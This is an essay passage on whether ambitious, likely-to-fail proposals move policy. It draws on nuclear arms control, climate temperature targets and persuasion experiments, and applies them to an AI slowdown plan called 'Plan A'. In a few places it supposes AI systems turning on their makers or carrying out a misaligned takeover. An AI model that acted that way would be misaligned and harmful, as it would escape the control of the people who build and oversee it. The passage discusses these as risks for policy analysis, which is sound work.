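The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) is the best case for making ambitious demands. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 with its dual-track decision. NATO would deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and in the meantime the United States would offer to negotiate limits on both sides.

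Unlike Baruch, NATO had a public fallback with a date attached, and it could carry out the fallback without Soviet consent.

In November 1981 President Reagan made the offer much more ambitious. The United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its intermediate-range missiles. Reagan's Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, thought this was hopeless, arguing in his memoirs that the Soviets would not scrap existing missiles in exchange for missiles the Americans had yet to deploy. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had championed the zero option, argued that a mere reduction would leave Europe little safer, because the Soviets could quickly move SS-20s back from Asia. In *Deadly Gambits* (1984), the journalist Strobe Talbott portrayed Perle as not wanting any agreement. Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons and seems to have been sincere.

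In July 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, went for a walk in the Swiss mountains with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and they worked out a compromise without instructions from their governments. Each side would have 75 missile launchers in Europe. The Americans would give up the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that could hit Soviet targets within about ten minutes, and deploy only slower cruise missiles. The Soviets would keep 225 SS-20 warheads in Europe and another 270 in Asia. Both governments rejected the deal.

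American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, despite huge protests, and the Soviets walked out of the talks. Negotiations resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate all of their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, and each had sent inspectors to watch the other do it.

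Supporters of the zero option say Reagan got a better treaty by refusing to settle for less. Nitze's deal would have left the Soviets with 495 SS-20 warheads, and the treaty left them with none. But Moscow had also rejected Nitze's deal, so it is not clear that Reagan passed up a real alternative. The zero option also produced no agreement for more than three years.

The American missiles themselves gave Moscow a reason to bargain. In December 1982, a year before the deployment, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to cut the SS-20s in Europe to 162, matching the number of British and French missiles. Once the American missiles arrived, Washington had something to trade. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that his predecessors' decision to deploy the SS-20 was reckless and compared the Pershing II to a pistol at his country's head. But the American missiles were also in place during 1984,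 when there were no talks.

Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and in 1988 he announced large cuts in Soviet conventional forces without asking for anything in return. He might well have cut the SS-20s too, even if Reagan had never demanded it.

Gorbachev therefore best explains the timing. The deployed missiles help explain why he gave this treaty priority, and the zero option helps explain why the two sides agreed on zero missiles rather than a lower limit. Reagan had proposed zero in public, so the Americans could not easily refuse when Gorbachev accepted, though some would have liked to. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander, criticised the deal because he thought Europe needed the missiles. An ambitious offer can be hard to withdraw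 once the other side accepts it, even if some of the people who made it were counting on a refusal.

The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a missile that broke it.

### Prague and the prohibition treaty

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Obama set out something like a tiered plan. He committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, but said that this might not happen in his lifetime. In the meantime, the United States would keep a nuclear arsenal and take smaller steps. It would negotiate a new treaty with Russia, ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, seek an end to the production of bomb material, and lead an effort to secure vulnerable nuclear material within four years.

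A year later, Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. They had announced the talks four days before Obama's speech in Prague, as the previous treaty was due to expire in December 2009. Although Obama had called for abolition, his administration tried to win over the Senate by promising about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons.

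The speech had more influence on the effort to secure nuclear material. That effort led to four summits between 2010 and 2016, where governments promised to improve security, and several countries got rid of all their highly enriched uranium. The other two steps failed. The Senate never voted on the test ban again, and talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons never began.

*Introducing Plan A* reports that tensions over Ukraine led to the suspension of New START in 2023, and that the treaty expired in 2026.

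Countries without nuclear weapons had lost patience with small steps. In 2017, 122 of them voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Its supporters did not expect the nuclear powers to sign soon, but they hoped the ban would stigmatise the weapons, as earlier treaties had stigmatised chemical weapons and landmines. The ban came into force in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. Obama's speech may have raised expectations that the treaty's supporters then tried to meet, but his administration opposed the negotiations and urged its NATO allies to vote against them.

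### Five cases, two rivals

In the table, each proposal stands next to the main agreement that followed it.

| Proposal | Later agreement | Delay | How much of the proposal it contained | New leader in Moscow in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | IAEA, 1957 | 11 years | Inspection, but not ownership | Yes |
| Open Skies, 1955 | Treaty on Open Skies, 1992 | 37 years | Most | Yes |
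| General disarmament, 1961 | Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 2 years | Very little | No |
| Zero option, 1981 | INF Treaty, 1987 | 6 years | All | Yes |
| Abolition, 2009 | New START, 2010 | 1 year | Little | No |

The two quick agreements kept the least of the original proposals, and diplomats were already working on both subjects. The two that came closest to the original proposals both depended on Gorbachev's change of course. Ambitious proposals seem to have worked mainly by being available when a leader wanted to use them, much as Milton Friedman suggested.

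Leaders and officials can also change their minds as they leave office. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, had wanted to demand political reforms in the Soviet Union in return for atomic cooperation. In September 1945, shortly before he retired, he urged the cabinet to offer Moscow a deal without that condition. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that advocates of idealistic policies should look for officials like him, who can leave a legacy at little risk to themselves.

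Five famous cases cannot show how often such proposals succeed, because people remember the zero option for coming true and nobody keeps a list of the offers that led nowhere. The cases are also not independent, since they all involve the same two rivals and Gorbachev accounts for both of the best results. American Heritage's *Disarmament Conferences* (1971) is gloomier, finding that almost every serious attempt at disarmament had made very little progress before a great catastrophe interrupted it.

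The purpose of an offer is also hard to establish afterwards. Eisenhower expected a refusal but would probably have welcomed an acceptance. Some of Reagan's officials wanted a refusal, but Reagan did not. Some backers of a proposal may intend it as propaganda while others hope it will be accepted, so its sincerity is a poor guide to what it will achieve.

### What is different about AI

Rodriguez and Cox asked Kokotajlo how an AI deal with China would compare with nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. He answered that nuclear weapons are much less dangerous than AI to the country that owns them. A bomb is extremely unlikely to go off by accident, but AIs could well turn on their makers. He also fears that a president could use superintelligence to become a dictator at home, which nuclear weapons would not make possible. If he is right, governments have a selfish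 reason to slow AI development that Truman and Stalin did not have to slow the nuclear arms race.

Governments have to believe in a danger before they will agree to control it. In 1946 people knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the risk of an AI accident is subtler, depends more on theory and can sound far-fetched. They also give several reasons why AI may be harder to control than the bomb. Private companies develop it, it has many more commercial uses, and its development is harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but nobody has identified a similar point beyond which more powerful AI would add little.

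Kokotajlo prefers a different precedent, the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries had been close to enemies, and the Soviets spied on the American bomb project throughout the war, but their staffs were in constant contact about supplies and strategy. He expects Plan A to look more like this, with hundreds of officials on each side regularly calling each other, than like a treaty that both governments sign and then carry out separately. But Germany was a common enemy that had already attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. AI would be a comparable threat only if both governments in Plan A feared it more than they feared each other.

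AI negotiators would also have much less time, if takeoff is as close as Kokotajlo expects. The zero option took six years to become a treaty, and Open Skies took 37. Nuclear negotiators had time to wait for a leader like Gorbachev, or for satellites that made inspectors less necessary. Alexander estimates that the equipment to monitor data centres would take one to two years to prepare, so engineers would have to start well before the two governments agreed on anything.

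## What did climate targets that were likely to be missed achieve?

Most of the ambitious arms control proposals stalled because a rival refused them. But almost every government agreed to limit global warming to 2°C, and later to try for 1.5°C, although most experts thought governments would miss both limits. In the earlier formula, adoption was nearly complete and conditional success was low.

A temperature limit is much vaguer than Plan A. It sets a result and leaves each government to decide what to do about it, which made an agreement easier to sign.

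### How governments chose the limits

Both limits refer to the rise in average global temperature since before industrialisation. The 2°C figure goes back to the 1970s, when the economist William Nordhaus noted that warming much beyond it would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. The European Union's environment ministers endorsed it in 1996, and European governments pressed for it in the UN climate talks. At Copenhagen in 2009, a group of leaders put 2°C into an accord that the full conference took note of but did not adopt. The conference adopted the 2°C limit a year later at Cancún, although Bolivia objected that the deal was too weak.

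Small island states wanted a warming limit of 1.5°C, because rising seas could make some of them uninhabitable. By the Copenhagen summit, more than 100 countries, most of them poor, supported that limit. At Cancún the island states won a review of the 2°C limit, and in 2015 the officials running the review concluded that 2°C of warming was not safe. In Paris that December, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, led a coalition that grew to include the EU and the United States. The Paris Agreement commits governments to keep warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

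The big emitters gave up little by accepting the target. The Paris Agreement did not divide the necessary cuts among countries, and the United States obtained a statement that the agreement's article on climate damage gave no basis for compensation claims.

### What the experts expected

The AI Futures Project publishes odds for its plans. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, describes what each level of warming would involve, but Wynes, Davis and colleagues point out in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* that it doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios. Anyone who wanted the odds had to ask individual scientists.

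In April 2009, before the Copenhagen summit, the Guardian polled experts and found that almost nine in ten did not believe political efforts would keep warming below 2°C. Later surveys gave similar results. In 2021, 92 IPCC authors replied to a survey by the journal Nature. According to Education Career's *Scientists doubt reduction*, 60% of them expected at least 3°C by 2100, and only about one in five expected 2°C or less. Wynes and colleagues surveyed 211 IPCC authors, of whom 86% expected more than 2°C, with a median estimate of 2.7°C, as AGCanada reported. When the Guardian ran another survey in 2024, 380 IPCC scientists replied, and only 6% thought the world would meet the 1.5°C limit, according to Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 10 May 2024* (2024). The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024) reports that 52% of the scientists under 50 expected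 at least 3°C, compared with 38% of those over 50.

The most worried scientists may have been the most likely to reply, and expertise in climate science does not make someone good at forecasting politics. But governments could see from their own pledges that they were likely to miss the targets. According to lecture slides by the psychologist Mark Hurlstone, the pledges they brought to Paris were enough only to hold warming to about 2.7°C, which is above both 2°C and the 1.5°C they endorsed there.

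### Pledge and review

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and China and India had no targets. From Copenhagen onwards, governments turned to pledge and review, in which each party makes its own promise and the others examine it.

Under the Paris Agreement, each country submits a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to replace it every five years with a more ambitious one. Governments report on their progress, and outside experts check the reports. Every five years, governments also compare their combined effort with the temperature goal. A country that misses its pledge faces no penalty.

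This system doesn't ensure that the pledges add up to the goal. Every government could keep its pledge and the world could still miss 1.5°C, with no particular government to blame. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) notes that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and that those on track have typically set targets weaker than their current trends.

Plan A's limits would be binding, so pledge and review is closer to the voluntary safety policies of AI companies such as Anthropic.

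### A laboratory version of Paris

Several months after the Paris conference, *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) reported on a small-scale version of the pledge-and-review system. In the experiment, 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played a game for real money in groups of five. The instructions did not mention climate change.

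Each player had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each, which stood for cheap emission cuts, and 15 red chips worth €1 each, which stood for expensive ones. Players could keep their chips or contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip, black or red, paid every player €0.05. A catastrophe would cost each player €20. It was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, and above that its probability fell steadily, reaching zero at 100 chips.

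Above 50 chips, each extra chip therefore cut the risk by two percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player:

benefit to the contributor = €0.40 + €0.05 = €0.45

benefit to the whole group = 5 × €0.45 = €2.25

Contributing a red chip cost its owner €1, so it was good for the group but bad for the owner. Each player would go home with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if everyone contributed nothing, including money from a separate fund of €19.

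Every member of a group proposed a target, and the median became the group's target. Players then made individual pledges before contributing chips in two rounds. They could see one another's choices throughout, but could ignore the target and their own pledges. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as German schools do. Depending on the version, they did this before the contributions, between the two rounds or at the end.

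In all four versions of the game, average pledges fell short of the targets, and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading led players to propose higher targets, by about 13 chips in two of the three graded versions, and to pledge more, but it had little effect on what they gave. The biggest increase in contributions, 19%, came when players graded each other at the end. The average risk of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62% in that version, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine.

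In the regressions, a target 13 chips higher was associated with about 2.7 more chips pledged per player, but each extra chip pledged was associated with only 0.3 more chips contributed. Players' expectations of each other mattered more. For each extra chip that players expected the others to give on average, they gave about 0.8 more.

Groups that chose the maximum target of 100 chips contributed 70 on average, compared with 59 for the rest. This doesn't show that high targets raise contributions, because groups set their own, and cooperative people may choose higher ones. Eleven groups gave themselves a better than even chance of avoiding catastrophe, and six made sure of it. Their average targets were 94 and 85 chips, not a large difference, but members of the successful groups gave more than twice as much in the first round.

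Players also noticed broken promises. When they graded each other before contributing, those who had pledged more got better grades. But at the end, they got worse grades than players who had contributed the same amount and pledged less.

Governments have a harder task than these students, because there are far more than five of them and they state their pledges in ways that are hard to compare. Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that review does harm, but recommended adding narrower agreements, such as one then under negotiation to phase down HFCs, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. Governments signed that agreement in Kigali four months later.

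### Pledges and public opinion

A pledge without penalties might still matter if it changes what voters will accept. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2020) asked several thousand American adults to imagine a future in which the United States either stayed out of the Paris Agreement or joined and pledged a specific cut in emissions. The respondents then compared three policies. One cut emissions by 25% and cost the average household $32 a month, another cut them by 10% for $10 a month, and the third did nothing. The researchers told them which policies would honour the pledge.

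| American pledge | Prefer 25% cut to no action | Prefer 25% cut to 10% cut | Prefer 10% cut to no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 74% |
| 10% | 76% | 28% | 84% |
| 25% | 78% | 65% | 75% |
| 30% | 69% | 57% | 71% |

A pledge of 25% raised support for the bigger cut from a minority to a majority. It also raised Republican support for the 25% cut over no action from 46% to 66%. For anyone who wanted the bigger cut, a pledge of 10% was worse than no pledge because it made the smaller cut look sufficient.

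The 30% pledge is the nearest equivalent to an ideal plan that nobody will carry out, since none of the policies on offer would have met it. Tingley and Tomz say that it backfired, and it did produce less support for the 25% cut than a pledge of exactly 25%. But support for that cut was still higher than with no pledge. Only the 10% cut had less support than with no pledge, by a margin small enough to be chance. So the main harm of promising too much was losing some of the support that a better-judged pledge would have gained.

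The experiment measured opinions about an imaginary future, and its excessive pledge was only slightly excessive. A promise of 80% might have looked absurd. The pledges were also national, and voters may care less about a global temperature limit that no single government has promised to deliver.

### From a number to a law

The best evidence that the 1.5°C limit had an effect is how lawyers and legislators used it. At Paris, governments asked the IPCC to study what 1.5°C would involve. In its 2018 report, the IPCC found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero, where people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit, by about 2050. Before that report, 1.5°C had been mainly an aspiration. Borenstein (2026), in *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says*, writes that it became the generally accepted goal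 after scientists found that 2°C would cause dramatic harms that 1.5°C would not.

The effect is easiest to trace in Britain, where the law already required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050, based on the 2°C limit. A week after the IPCC report, ministers asked their official advisers whether the target should change, and in June 2019 Parliament raised it to net zero. The EU passed its own net-zero law in 2021, and by the end of that year countries with net-zero targets produced about 90% of the world's GDP.

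Judges used the limits too. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions to 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020, relying on IPCC estimates of what rich countries had to do to stay below 2°C. The Netherlands narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of the country's climate law because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. Within months, parliament moved the country's net-zero date from 2050 to 2045. A Dutch court also ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45%, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2024.

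In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion that Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, had campaigned for. The judges treated 1.5°C as the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal and said that governments' pledges must reflect their highest possible ambition. The opinion is not binding, but campaigners still use it. Greenpeace, for example, cites it to argue that 1.5°C remains the agreed commitment even though the world is about to pass it.

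Kokotajlo hopes Plan A will provide a similar floor, a standard that people can hold weaker proposals to. But judges could use the climate limits because governments had signed them. A plan published by AI strategists has no legal force, so only voters and journalists could use it this way.

### How far is the world from its targets?

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares countries' promises with what the temperature limits require. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the summary of the October 2026 edition. Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. UNEP concludes that it is too late to keep warming below 1.5°C, or even within 0.1°C above it. Under the best remaining course, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100.

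| Cut in emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Warming would reach 2.6°C this century if countries kept their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

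Both figures are lower than the forecasts from before Paris, but the size of the fall depends on which forecasts are compared. At COP31, the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, the hosts circulated a draft decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), that praised a fall from more than 4°C, "according to some projections", to about 2.6°C. This compares the high end of the old forecasts with a future in which every government keeps its promises. Greenpeace International puts the forecasts at the time of Paris at 3–3.5°C, which is 0.2–0.7°C above the 2.8°C expected under current policies. Some of the fall also comes from changes in method, to which PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of one year's improvement.

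Emissions have grown more slowly since the Paris Agreement, by 0.8% a year compared with 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Had they kept growing at the earlier rate, the world would have emitted about 64 billion tonnes in 2025, over 5 billion more than it did. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

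### How much was cheap solar power?

Governments might have done much of this without any temperature limit, because clean energy became cheap. The prices of solar panels and electric car batteries each fell by about 90% in the 2010s. UNEP notes that since the Paris Agreement, solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts.

Solar prices began falling decades before Cancún. Panels have become roughly 20% cheaper each time installed capacity has doubled. Germany, which did much to create the early market, passed its main solar subsidy law in 2000, and Chinese factories then cut costs by producing on a huge scale. Once panels were cheap, people bought them for reasons unrelated to climate targets. Pakistan became one of the world's largest importers of panels in 2024, largely because its grid electricity was expensive and unreliable.

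UNEP has given the Paris Agreement more credit, saying in 2025 that it had played a key role in lowering projected warming and spurring renewable energy (Balkan Green Energy News, *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*, 2025). One plausible mechanism is that governments that had promised to cut emissions subsidised solar panels, which increased production and lowered prices even for buyers who did not care about the climate. But UNEP supports the UN talks, so it is not a neutral judge of them.

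Emissions have hardly fallen in cement, steel and aviation, where clean technology is still expensive. They should have fallen there too if the targets had been the main cause of cuts elsewhere. This suggests that governments mostly acted where action was becoming cheap. Nobody can measure exactly how much the targets contributed because, as Barrett and Dannenberg pointed out, we can't observe a world in which governments never negotiated the Paris Agreement.

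Cheap solar panels let governments move towards the target without much sacrifice and let companies make money by helping. AI safety might advance in the same way if a safety technique also made AI systems more useful, but not through a slowdown, which would require companies to give up revenue.

### Did the goal let governments pretend?

In 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement, the political scientist David Victor and the astrophysicist Charles Kennel published a comment in Nature, *Ditch the 2°C warming goal*. They called the goal "effectively unachievable" (quoted in Eco-Business, *Ditch UN temperature target for global warming, study says*) and said it let politicians "pretend that they are organising for action" (quoted in edie). They proposed replacing it with a set of planetary "vital signs", such as the amount of heat in the oceans.

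Climate scientists objected at once. In *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, a post on the blog RealClimate, Stefan Rahmstorf (2014) wrote that the pair's arguments "don't hold water". Climate Analytics' *Rebuttal of "Ditch the 2°C warming goal!"* rejected both of their main claims, that 2°C was out of reach and that governments could not translate it into limits on emissions. Others worried about the politics, and Dickinson College's *Ditch the 2°C limit?* called reopening such a hard-won agreement "an invitation to inaction".

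Victor and Kennel's forecast has held up so far, since even full delivery of today's pledges would miss 2°C by a wide margin. Their argument about the goal's effects was less convincing. Britain's net-zero law and the court rulings came later, and all of them relied on a temperature limit. A judge would be very unlikely to order a government to cut its emissions because of an ocean heat reading. Governments did pretend to be acting on warming, but they might have done so just as easily with a dozen indicators to choose from.

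### Keeping a target feasible on paper

Oliver Geden, a German policy researcher, made a different criticism in Nature in 2015. For years, scientific advisers had told governments that time was running out to limit warming to 2°C but that they could still do it if they acted now. Geden argued that the advisers could keep saying this after each year of inaction only because they kept changing their assumptions, and that they were risking public trust in climate research.

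The arithmetic shows how this works. Warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have emitted, so a temperature limit implies a budget. Suppose that 1,000 billion tonnes remain and that the world emits 40 billion a year. If emissions fall by a constant percentage each year, staying within the budget requires:

annual cut = yearly emissions ÷ remaining budget = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

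After ten years without cuts, 600 billion tonnes of the budget remain and emissions must fall by 6.7% a year. After twenty years, they must fall by 20% a year, far faster than any large economy has managed for long. But if a modeller assumes that people will later remove 400 billion tonnes from the air, the budget returns to 600 billion and the required cut to 6.7%. This assumption makes the target look feasible again, although nobody has yet cut emissions or removed any from the air.

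In the 2026 Emissions Gap Report, UNEP replaced its previous path to 1.5°C, which assumed that cuts had started in 2020, with one that starts in 2025 and allows a higher peak in temperature. Under the most generous reading of the new pledges, this reduces the emissions gap in 2035 from 25 billion tonnes to 16 billion. The new path also depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, which UNEP admits may not be possible.

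Unlike the advisers Geden criticised, UNEP announced the change and explained that the old path was lost, but it did so late. In headlines about the gap report, Carbon Brief gave the world three years to save the 1.5°C target in 2016 and described it as slipping out of reach in 2019. According to Scientific American, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, was still saying in November 2025 that 1.5°C might remain "within reach", less than a year before the UN called exceeding it unavoidable.

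AI strategists may face the same temptation. In *AI 2040*, the deal with China begins in 2029. If that year passes without a deal, its authors could either say the plan has expired or move the date and assume that alignment research will go faster. Publishing odds makes the second choice harder to hide, because readers can check whether the estimates fall as time runs out.

### Are the net-zero pledges credible?

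Most net-zero dates fall long after the politicians who set them will have left office. In a 2023 article in Science, Rogelj and colleagues graded 35 net-zero targets. They asked whether each target was legally binding, whether the government had published a credible plan, and whether its current policies would reduce emissions over the next decade. They had low confidence in about 90% of them.

If every government met its net-zero target, they estimated, warming by 2100 would be about 1.7°C, but current policies alone would lead to about 2.6°C. An official who wants to sound hopeful can accurately quote the first figure, and a critic can accurately quote the second.

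The same test could apply to AI plans. A company's promise to stop if its models become too dangerous is more credible if a regulator can enforce it, if the company has said exactly what would trigger it, and if the company already holds back models when safety tests go badly.

### After 1.5°C

UNEP conceded in September 2026 that the world will pass 1.5°C within the next few years. According to Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*, this was the first time the agency had called staying below the limit impossible rather than unlikely. Inger Andersen, who runs UNEP, told reporters that 1.5°C "is still the goal" but that the world must now approach it from above. The new term is overshoot, meaning a period above the limit before temperatures come back down. The climate scientist Rob Jackson told Borenstein that this plan was absolutely the best hope and absolutely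 not likely, which is close to what Greenblatt said about Plan A.

Campaigners have mostly tried to stop people from giving up. One told Common Dreams that overshoot "doesn't have to mean surrender". Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, accused UNEP of describing the problem without showing how to solve it. In the group's *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), he and his colleagues complain that UNEP mentioned phasing out fossil fuels only once, in passing. They think the most ambitious emissions cuts could still bring warming well below 1.5°C by the end of the century.

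Missing a climate target narrowly is much better than missing it badly, because each tenth of a degree does additional damage. This is only partly true of AI plans. Lifland estimates better odds with each extra increment of time, so even a short slowdown has some value. But a misaligned takeover either happens or it doesn't, and people could not return to safety afterwards in the way that UNEP hopes the world can return to 1.5°C.

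Evidence on whether trust or effort fell as the 1.5°C target became less likely to be met is indirect and mixed. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted new pledges, which suggests that governments have not abandoned the system. But projected warming if countries keep their pledges is now 2.6°C, up from 2.3–2.5°C in the 2025 report. Some of that increase probably has nothing to do with disillusionment. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 under a president who had always opposed it, and UNEP had estimated that American policy would add about 0.1°C, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

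The Antalya conference ended on 22 November without adopting its main decision. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries were willing to accept the weaker text. Chatterjee and Kung write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of those countries. A European delegate would probably blame the governments that refused to name fossil fuels. The dispute was about who should do what and who should pay, as it had been when 1.5°C still seemed possible.

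## Does an ambitious proposal pull policy towards it?

Unlike the 1.5°C limit, Plan A has no legal force, so it can move policy only by changing what people think or ask for. Researchers have tested several ways an extreme proposal might do this, though mostly on students, survey respondents and people playing business games.

### First offers

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgements and offers towards it. *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), by the psychologists Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler, reports three experiments in which pairs of students negotiated, in one case over the sale of a pharmaceutical plant. Whoever made the first offer got a better deal on average, whether they were buying or selling. A later meta-analysis of negotiation experiments by Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening figure and the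 final one, so the opening figure accounted for about a quarter of the variation in results.

Galinsky and Mussweiler also found that the advantage disappeared when the other negotiator focused on their own target, on the worst price the opponent would accept, or on what the opponent would do without a deal. Officials who work on AI usually have their own targets, such as staying ahead of China, so they may be hard to anchor.

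Extreme offers can also end the talks. In two experiments for *Starting High and Ending with Nothing*, Martin Schweinsberg and colleagues (2012) found that extreme first offers offended powerful and weak negotiators alike, but mainly the weak ones walked away. Suppose a moderate opening always leads to a deal worth 50, and an extreme one leads to a deal worth 60 if the talks survive. The extreme opening is then worse if it ends the talks more than one time in six. China is the weaker party in AI, and it walks out in the AI Futures Project's sketches of failed talks.

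These experiments apply directly to a president who makes an offer to Beijing, but much less to researchers who publish a scenario. The researchers have nothing to trade, and a reader who dislikes their proposal doesn't have to make a counteroffer.

People are more likely to remember a single number than the details of a plan. Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of Plan A, wanted all the dates removed because he expected people to fixate on 2040 and ignore the details. Mowshowitz replied in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that critics would then have mocked the plan for having no dates. If readers do fixate on 2040, anchoring might help the authors a little by making a delay of two or three years sound modest.

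### A large request before a small one

Campaigners sometimes hope that people who refuse a big demand will feel obliged to accept a smaller one. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) tested this in *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance*. They stopped 72 students on a university campus and asked some of them to spend two hours a week for at least two years as unpaid counsellors to young offenders. All of those students refused. The experimenter then asked whether they would take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours.

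| What the student heard | Agreed to the zoo trip |
|---|---|
| Only the zoo request | 17% |
| A description of both requests, then the zoo request | 25% |
| The large request, and after refusing it, the zoo request | 50% |

Hearing about the counselling job made little difference unless the student had refused it. Cialdini proposed that people treat the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return.

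Another of the team's experiments is more relevant to AI policy. Of the students who heard only the small request, 32% agreed to it. That rose to 56% when the same person had made the large request first, but fell to 11% when a different person had. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the drop from 32% to 11% could be chance. But the technique didn't work when the small request came from a second person, who had conceded nothing.

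Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the original zoo experiment in Germany with a larger sample, after publishing their method and predictions, and got similar results. Thomas Feeley and colleagues (2012) combined 35 years of studies and found that the technique reliably increased the number of people who said yes, but they found no reliable increase in the number who then did what they had promised.

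On this evidence, an ambitious plan from one organisation does not help another organisation's modest bill. The AI Futures Project came closer to Cialdini's method when it followed Plan A with domestic proposals four weeks later. But no government had refused Plan A by then, and the team offered the domestic rules as a possible first step towards an international deal, so it had made no concession for governments to return. Officials also answer to voters and superiors, and they may feel less need than a student approached on campus to be polite to the person asking.

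### Radical demands and radical tactics

A movement's radical flank is the part that wants more, or acts more aggressively, than the rest. It might make moderates look reasonable, or it might discredit the whole movement. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested both possibilities in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, using two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other, which they preregistered, about climate change. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group and also read about another group in the same movement.

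Support for a moderate group rose when another group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more. A group that made much more radical demands but behaved peacefully did little to increase support for the moderates.

This weakens the hope that Plan A will make smaller proposals look sensible, because Plan A is an extreme demand made politely. It also weakens the hope that more radical proposals might help Plan A. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty similar to that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). Alexander had already written in *Introducing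 Plan A* that its supporters are "the good cop here", because a frightened public might otherwise demand something that the industry would like much less. If Simpson and his colleagues are right, that contrast will help Plan A only if someone does something alarming, and a bill may not be enough.

The effect of radical tactics also shows up outside the laboratory, but it is small. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days by climbing the gantries above it. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), by Markus Ostarek and colleagues, draws on surveys of 1,415 British adults taken before and after the protests. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth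 rose by two or three percentage points. There was no comparison group that had missed the protests, so something else in the news could explain part of the rise. Supporting a charity is also very different from supporting a particular law.

### Goals that are too high

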